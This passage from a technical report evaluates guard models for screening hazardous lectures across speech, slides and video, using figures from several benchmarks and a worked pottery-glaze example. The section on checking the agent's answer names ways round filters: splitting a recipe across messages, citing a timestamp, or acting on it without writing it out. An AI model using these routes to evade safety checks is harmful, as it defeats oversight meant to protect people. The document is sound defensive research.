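A developer could also reduce false alarms by flagging a lecture only if it includes both the names of materials and their amounts, so a talk on the history of kaolin would pass. The rule would still flag harmless lectures that contain some other recipe with the same ingredients, and it would miss silent demonstrations with no text on screen. There seems to be no published measurement of this combined check on hazardous lectures. Its recall would depend partly on how well OCR reads the slides.

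A guard model that takes images can read a slide without OCR. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as guards, seven general-purpose and eight trained for the job. In one test, the picture contained a harmful phrase in print, but the accompanying prompt was harmless. The models caught 78% of these cases on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 99%.

They did much worse when a text and a picture were harmless separately but harmful together. Average recall fell to 39%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 71% and the weakest guard at 5%. So a guard that receives both the pottery slide with the colored dots and the speech that explains them may still fail to connect the two.

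### Guard models that take sound

Because a transcript leaves out some sounds, AudioGuard has a second branch that analyzes the audio itself for children's voices, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and noises such as gunfire, screams and breaking glass. Rules then combine the two branches' results. For example, a rule can block sexual content only when the speaker sounds like a child. A developer can change these rules without retraining either branch.

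On clips without speech, *AudioGuard* correctly identified the type of harmful sound 87.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3 and 72.0% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. Across all seven test sets, it got both the sound and the content right 87.1% of the time and took 1.4 seconds per clip. Gemini 3 got 74.0% right and took 3.2 seconds, though that includes sending the audio over the internet. Both would take longer on a 50-minute lecture.

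The results also depend on the confidence threshold at which the system raises an alarm. At the best threshold, average accuracy on AudioGuard's own three test sets was 86.6%. It fell to 35.8% at the lowest threshold and 40.4% at the highest. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more hazardous lectures could therefore make the filter unusable.

The sound branch would add nothing for the pottery lecture, because the workshop noises contain none of the recipe. Some demonstrations teach through sound, such as when a mechanic listens for a change in an engine's pitch. AudioGuard has no category for that, since its list of noises covers only signs of violence, sex or distress.

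For lectures, the more useful ability is recognizing harmful speech without a transcript. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, average recall was 90% for harmful audio and 86% for harmful text. But performance can depend heavily on the kind of speech. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard trained to screen text, images, video and sound. Its larger version had an F1 score of 99.95% on the spoken requests in Jailbreak-AudioBench, but only 45.4% on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. Lectures, like the speech in MuTox, aren't requests, so the near-perfect score is a poor guide to how the guard would handle them.

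### Guard models that take video

Guards are least reliable when the harm is only in the pictures. The table gives results for six of the 13 models Wang and colleagues tested on video, and the average for all 13. For the column on requests for instructions, they paired harmless videos with prompts worded like those in jailbreak tests. Many of these prompts ask for a tutorial on whatever the video shows.

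| Model | Harmful videos caught, without sound or text | Harmless videos flagged, ordinary question | Harmless videos flagged, request for instructions | Blank videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general) | 65% | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general) | 31% | 14% | 59% | 0% |
| OmniGuard-7B (guard) | 26% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B (guard) | 8% | 47% | 29% | 0% |
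| MultiGuard (guard) | 98% | 0% | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (general) | 100% | 44% | 96% | 50% |
| Average of all 13 | 42% | 15% | 39% | 8% |

The average recall of 42% makes the models look better than they are. The two models that caught nearly all the harmful videos also flagged at least half of the blank ones, so they can't have been responding only to harmful content. Without those two, the average falls to 31%.

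False alarms on requests for instructions matter for students, who often want an agent to turn a demonstration into steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 59% of harmless videos when the prompt asked for instructions, compared with 14% when it asked an ordinary question. Showing the guard the user's request can help it detect a hazard, but can also make it respond to the wording of the request instead of the video.

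Average recall was 93% when the input combined video, sound and text, probably because the words often revealed the harm. This is encouraging for narrated lectures, but silent demonstrations remain hard to screen.

Guards can look much better in their developers' own tests than in independent ones. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B's developers reported F1 scores of 90% and 96% on two collections of crime and violence footage, but its training data included samples from both. The 8% in the table comes from videos the guard had not trained on. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported in *OmniGuard* that their guard consistently led in tests on text, images, sound and video, but it caught only about a quarter of the harmful videos in the independent test.

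A guard that runs on everything an agent opens also has to be fast. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes longer on difficult videos. It samples 2 to 20 frames, at most one per second, and resizes them to 384 by 384 pixels. A small classifier gives a first verdict in 0.04 seconds. If its confidence is below 90%, the system writes a description of each frame and a model reasons about which rule the video might break. These steps take about five seconds. The system averaged 1.76 seconds per video across the test.

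SafeLens put 76.7% of videos in the right category, averaged over six kinds of harm and one harmless class. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.9%. However, SafeLens wrongly flagged 20.5% of the harmless videos, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.4. Its fast classifier alone flagged 12.4%. Adding the slow step helped with abuse and misinformation but produced more false alarms.

Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 recordings, ten of them hazardous, and the guard flags 70% of the hazardous ones and 20.5% of the rest. It would stop seven hazardous recordings and about 203 harmless ones. Ordinary lectures would probably cause fewer false alarms, because SafeLens's harmless test videos came from a collection that pairs harmful material with harmless examples on similar subjects.

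With 20 frames from the pottery lecture, SafeLens would have a 27% chance of receiving the slide, and the amounts might be hard to read in the reduced image. Descriptions of frames can also leave out the meaning of text on the screen. In one example from Nahin and colleagues, a video containing misinformation showed a phone with text over it. Given only frames and descriptions, the model judged the video safe because it found no violence, harassment or sex.

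Checking every frame avoids the sampling problem. Nvidia's video generator Cosmos does this with its own output. As *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) explains, a classifier judges each frame separately, and a single unsafe frame is enough to flag the whole video. On a long lecture, this rule can cause many false alarms:

Chance of flagging a harmless video = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

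Here f is the false-positive rate per frame and n is the number of frames. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is 7% for 75 frames and 95% for 3,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but neighboring frames of a lecture look alike, so the real figure for 3,000 frames would be lower. A developer would still need an extremely accurate classifier or a rule that flags a recording only when several frames are classified as unsafe.

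Even a perfect frame classifier can miss a harmful sequence of ordinary actions. GuardReasoner-Omni gives the example of a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, in which no single frame shows the danger. The guard it describes is designed to follow the order of events, but the guard's 8% recall in the independent test suggests that this doesn't yet work reliably on unfamiliar videos.

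### Whether any of these guards covers technical hazards

The guards' categories mostly come from content moderation, which has different aims from hazard filtering. SafeLens has six categories, and a calm lecture on a dangerous laboratory technique fits none of them. The closest, illegal and regulated activities, covers weapons trafficking, arson, robbery and terrorism. AudioGuard has labels for weapons, drugs and terrorism, and a catch-all for other risks, but none for chemical, biological or cyber hazards.

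Omni-UBench comes closer, because one of its ten categories is cybersecurity threats, though none is specifically for chemical or biological hazards. Its results by category don't separate videos from other kinds of input, so we can't tell from them whether a guard would recognize a hacking lesson in a recording. The benchmark also defines unsafe examples by what a model is asked to do, and a lecture doesn't contain a request to a model.

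Four of the best guard models in Wang and colleagues' tests averaged about 90% accuracy on plainly unsafe categories such as illegal activity and fraud, but 73% on unlicensed professional advice, which is harder to classify. Technical teaching is probably more like professional advice, because the same explanation can be appropriate for one audience and dangerous for another.

A developer could try adding the missing hazard to a guard's written policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) warns that guards trained on fixed categories struggle with this, and that even LlavaGuard, an image guard designed to take policies into account, fails to recognize new kinds of harm. General-purpose models may be easier to adapt. Two of the three best models in Omni-UBench were not specially trained as guards, and a list of harm categories clearly helped Gemini in the *Distributed Implicit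 Harm* tests.

Developers could also train a guard on the missing hazard, and the examples may not all have to be videos. Wang and colleagues trained the general model Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard on text, images and sound, but no videos. Its recall on harmful videos rose from 13% to 46%, but its false alarm rate on harmless videos with requests for instructions also rose, from 16% to 37%. Training a guard on hazardous text might similarly help it catch more hazardous recordings, but it might also flag more of the harmless ones that students use.

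### Checking what the agent writes

A developer can also let the agent process the whole recording, then screen its answer. The classifier can catch the glaze recipe there whether the amounts came from the speech, the slide or the footage. The model has already combined material from all three, so the classifier gets a short, well-organized text instead of 6,000 spoken words. That text is much closer to the articles developers use to train text filters.

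This check also restricts harmless users less. Someone who asks about the history of glazes can use the lecture that contains the recipe, because only the answer has to be acceptable. A filter on sources would have to block the lecture for everyone.

The available measurements come from general safety tests. In the web-page study by Nawal and colleagues, checking answers stopped most harmful ones but also flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. The GuardReasoner-Omni study compared 18 guards on judging answers, and the highest average F1 score for written answers was 78.8%. So answers are no easier to classify than other text for general harms. A recipe for one specific hazard might be easier to classify, since the developer knows which ingredients and quantities to look for.

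An answer check also has gaps. A user could ask for the ingredients in one message and the amounts in another, and each answer would look harmless to a classifier that doesn't check the earlier messages. The agent might also tell the user to watch the lecture from minute 31, which passes on the recipe without stating it. An agent that can place orders or run code might act on the recipe without writing it out, and the check would miss this unless it covered the agent's actions.

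Agents often take notes as they work through long recordings. Checking these notes can stop a task before the agent uses them, but only if the hazardous part is in the notes. The notes on one section of the lecture might record only that a slide gave four amounts, so the developer should run the classifier on all the notes together as well as on each one.

The delay comes at the end, while the user is waiting. If the program displays the answer as the model writes it, the user may read part of the recipe before the check finishes. Holding the answer back avoids this but makes the agent seem slower.

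### Restricting which recordings an agent opens

The simplest restriction is to block video sites altogether. This needs no classifier and adds almost no delay, but it stops harmless recordings along with hazardous ones. The beginners in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so the loss to science students would probably be considerable.

A list of approved sources is less drastic, but a video from an approved source isn't necessarily safe. A university's channel may have thousands of harmless lectures and a few that a hazard policy would cover, and those few are more likely to be accurate than an anonymous upload. A list based on reputation would therefore let through some of the most useful hazardous material while excluding harmless demonstrations by amateurs.

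Any such restriction has to apply to every tool that can open a link. A developer shouldn't rely on a list of unsupported file types, because Gemini's web-page tool returned text for a YouTube address when tested.

Developers can also withhold the footage and give the agent only the transcript and slide text that the filter has checked. The filter may still make mistakes, but it examines everything the agent receives. The agent can't answer questions about movements or appearance, which may be acceptable for ordinary lectures, where speech and slides contain most of the lesson.

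### What video platforms remove

Platforms already filter out some dangerous recordings before any agent starts searching. YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* prohibits instructions for activities meant to kill or severely injure people, including making explosives for that purpose. It also prohibits demonstrations of hacking intended to steal passwords, compromise personal data or cause serious harm. The rules apply to videos, descriptions, comments and even links that a speaker reads aloud.

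YouTube makes limited exceptions for content with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context. One permitted example is a documentary that shows drug use but discourages it and doesn't explain how to make or buy drugs. In some cases, YouTube keeps a video but restricts it to adults, which protects children but doesn't limit what an adult's agent could learn from it.

A laboratory's hazard policy can cover much of what YouTube permits, because many of YouTube's rules depend on the purpose of the instructions. A professor who explains how a dangerous virus grows doesn't mean to hurt anyone, so the lecture may not break the rules, and if it did, YouTube could still allow it for its scientific context. A developer who has removed that knowledge from a model's weights worries about what the model could do with the lecture, whatever the professor intended. The *Deep Ignorance* filter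 removed scientific papers for the same reason, although journals had good reason to publish them.

The policy also has no figures for how many prohibited videos YouTube finds, or how long they stay online before YouTube finds them. YouTube asks users to report violations, so some videos must stay up for a while before anyone acts. Platform removal helps developers by reducing the worst material, but it isn't a substitute for a filter.

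### The arrangements compared

Developers can combine these checks and choose the more expensive ones to suit the recording. A narrated lecture could go through transcription and OCR, while a recording with little speech could go to a video guard. Running every check on every recording would catch more but also raise more false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 5% of harmless lectures and either one can block, the filter blocks almost 10% of them.

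The table applies each arrangement to the pottery lecture, treating the recipe as the hazard. "M" means researchers have measured the ability on other material. "I" marks an inference from how the arrangement works. Other sound and metadata contain none of the recipe, so covering those channels wouldn't help here.

| Arrangement | Speech: ingredient names | Other sound | On-screen text: quantities | Visible action: mixing | Metadata |
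|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the caption track | Covered if the captions match the speech (I) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) |
| Classify a fresh transcript | Covered, with errors in some terms (M) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) |
| Add OCR on 75 frames | Covered, with errors in some terms (M) | Not covered (I) | Covered, with reading errors (M) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) |
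| Guard model for sound | Covered (M) | Only alarming noises (M) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) |
| Guard model for video, 20 frames without sound | Not covered (I) | Not covered (I) | 27% chance of receiving the slide (I) | Often missed (M) | Not covered (I) |
| Check the agent's answer | Covered if the answer names them (I) | Only if the answer describes it (I) | Covered if the answer states them (I) | Only what the answer puts into words (I) | Only if the answer repeats it (I) |
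| Block the video site | Blocked (I) | Blocked (I) | Blocked (I) | Blocked (I) | Blocked on the site, but search results may still show it (I) |
| Give the agent only checked transcript and slide text | Checked, then passed on (I) | Withheld (I) | Checked, then passed on (I) | Withheld (I) | Withheld unless the developer adds it (I) |
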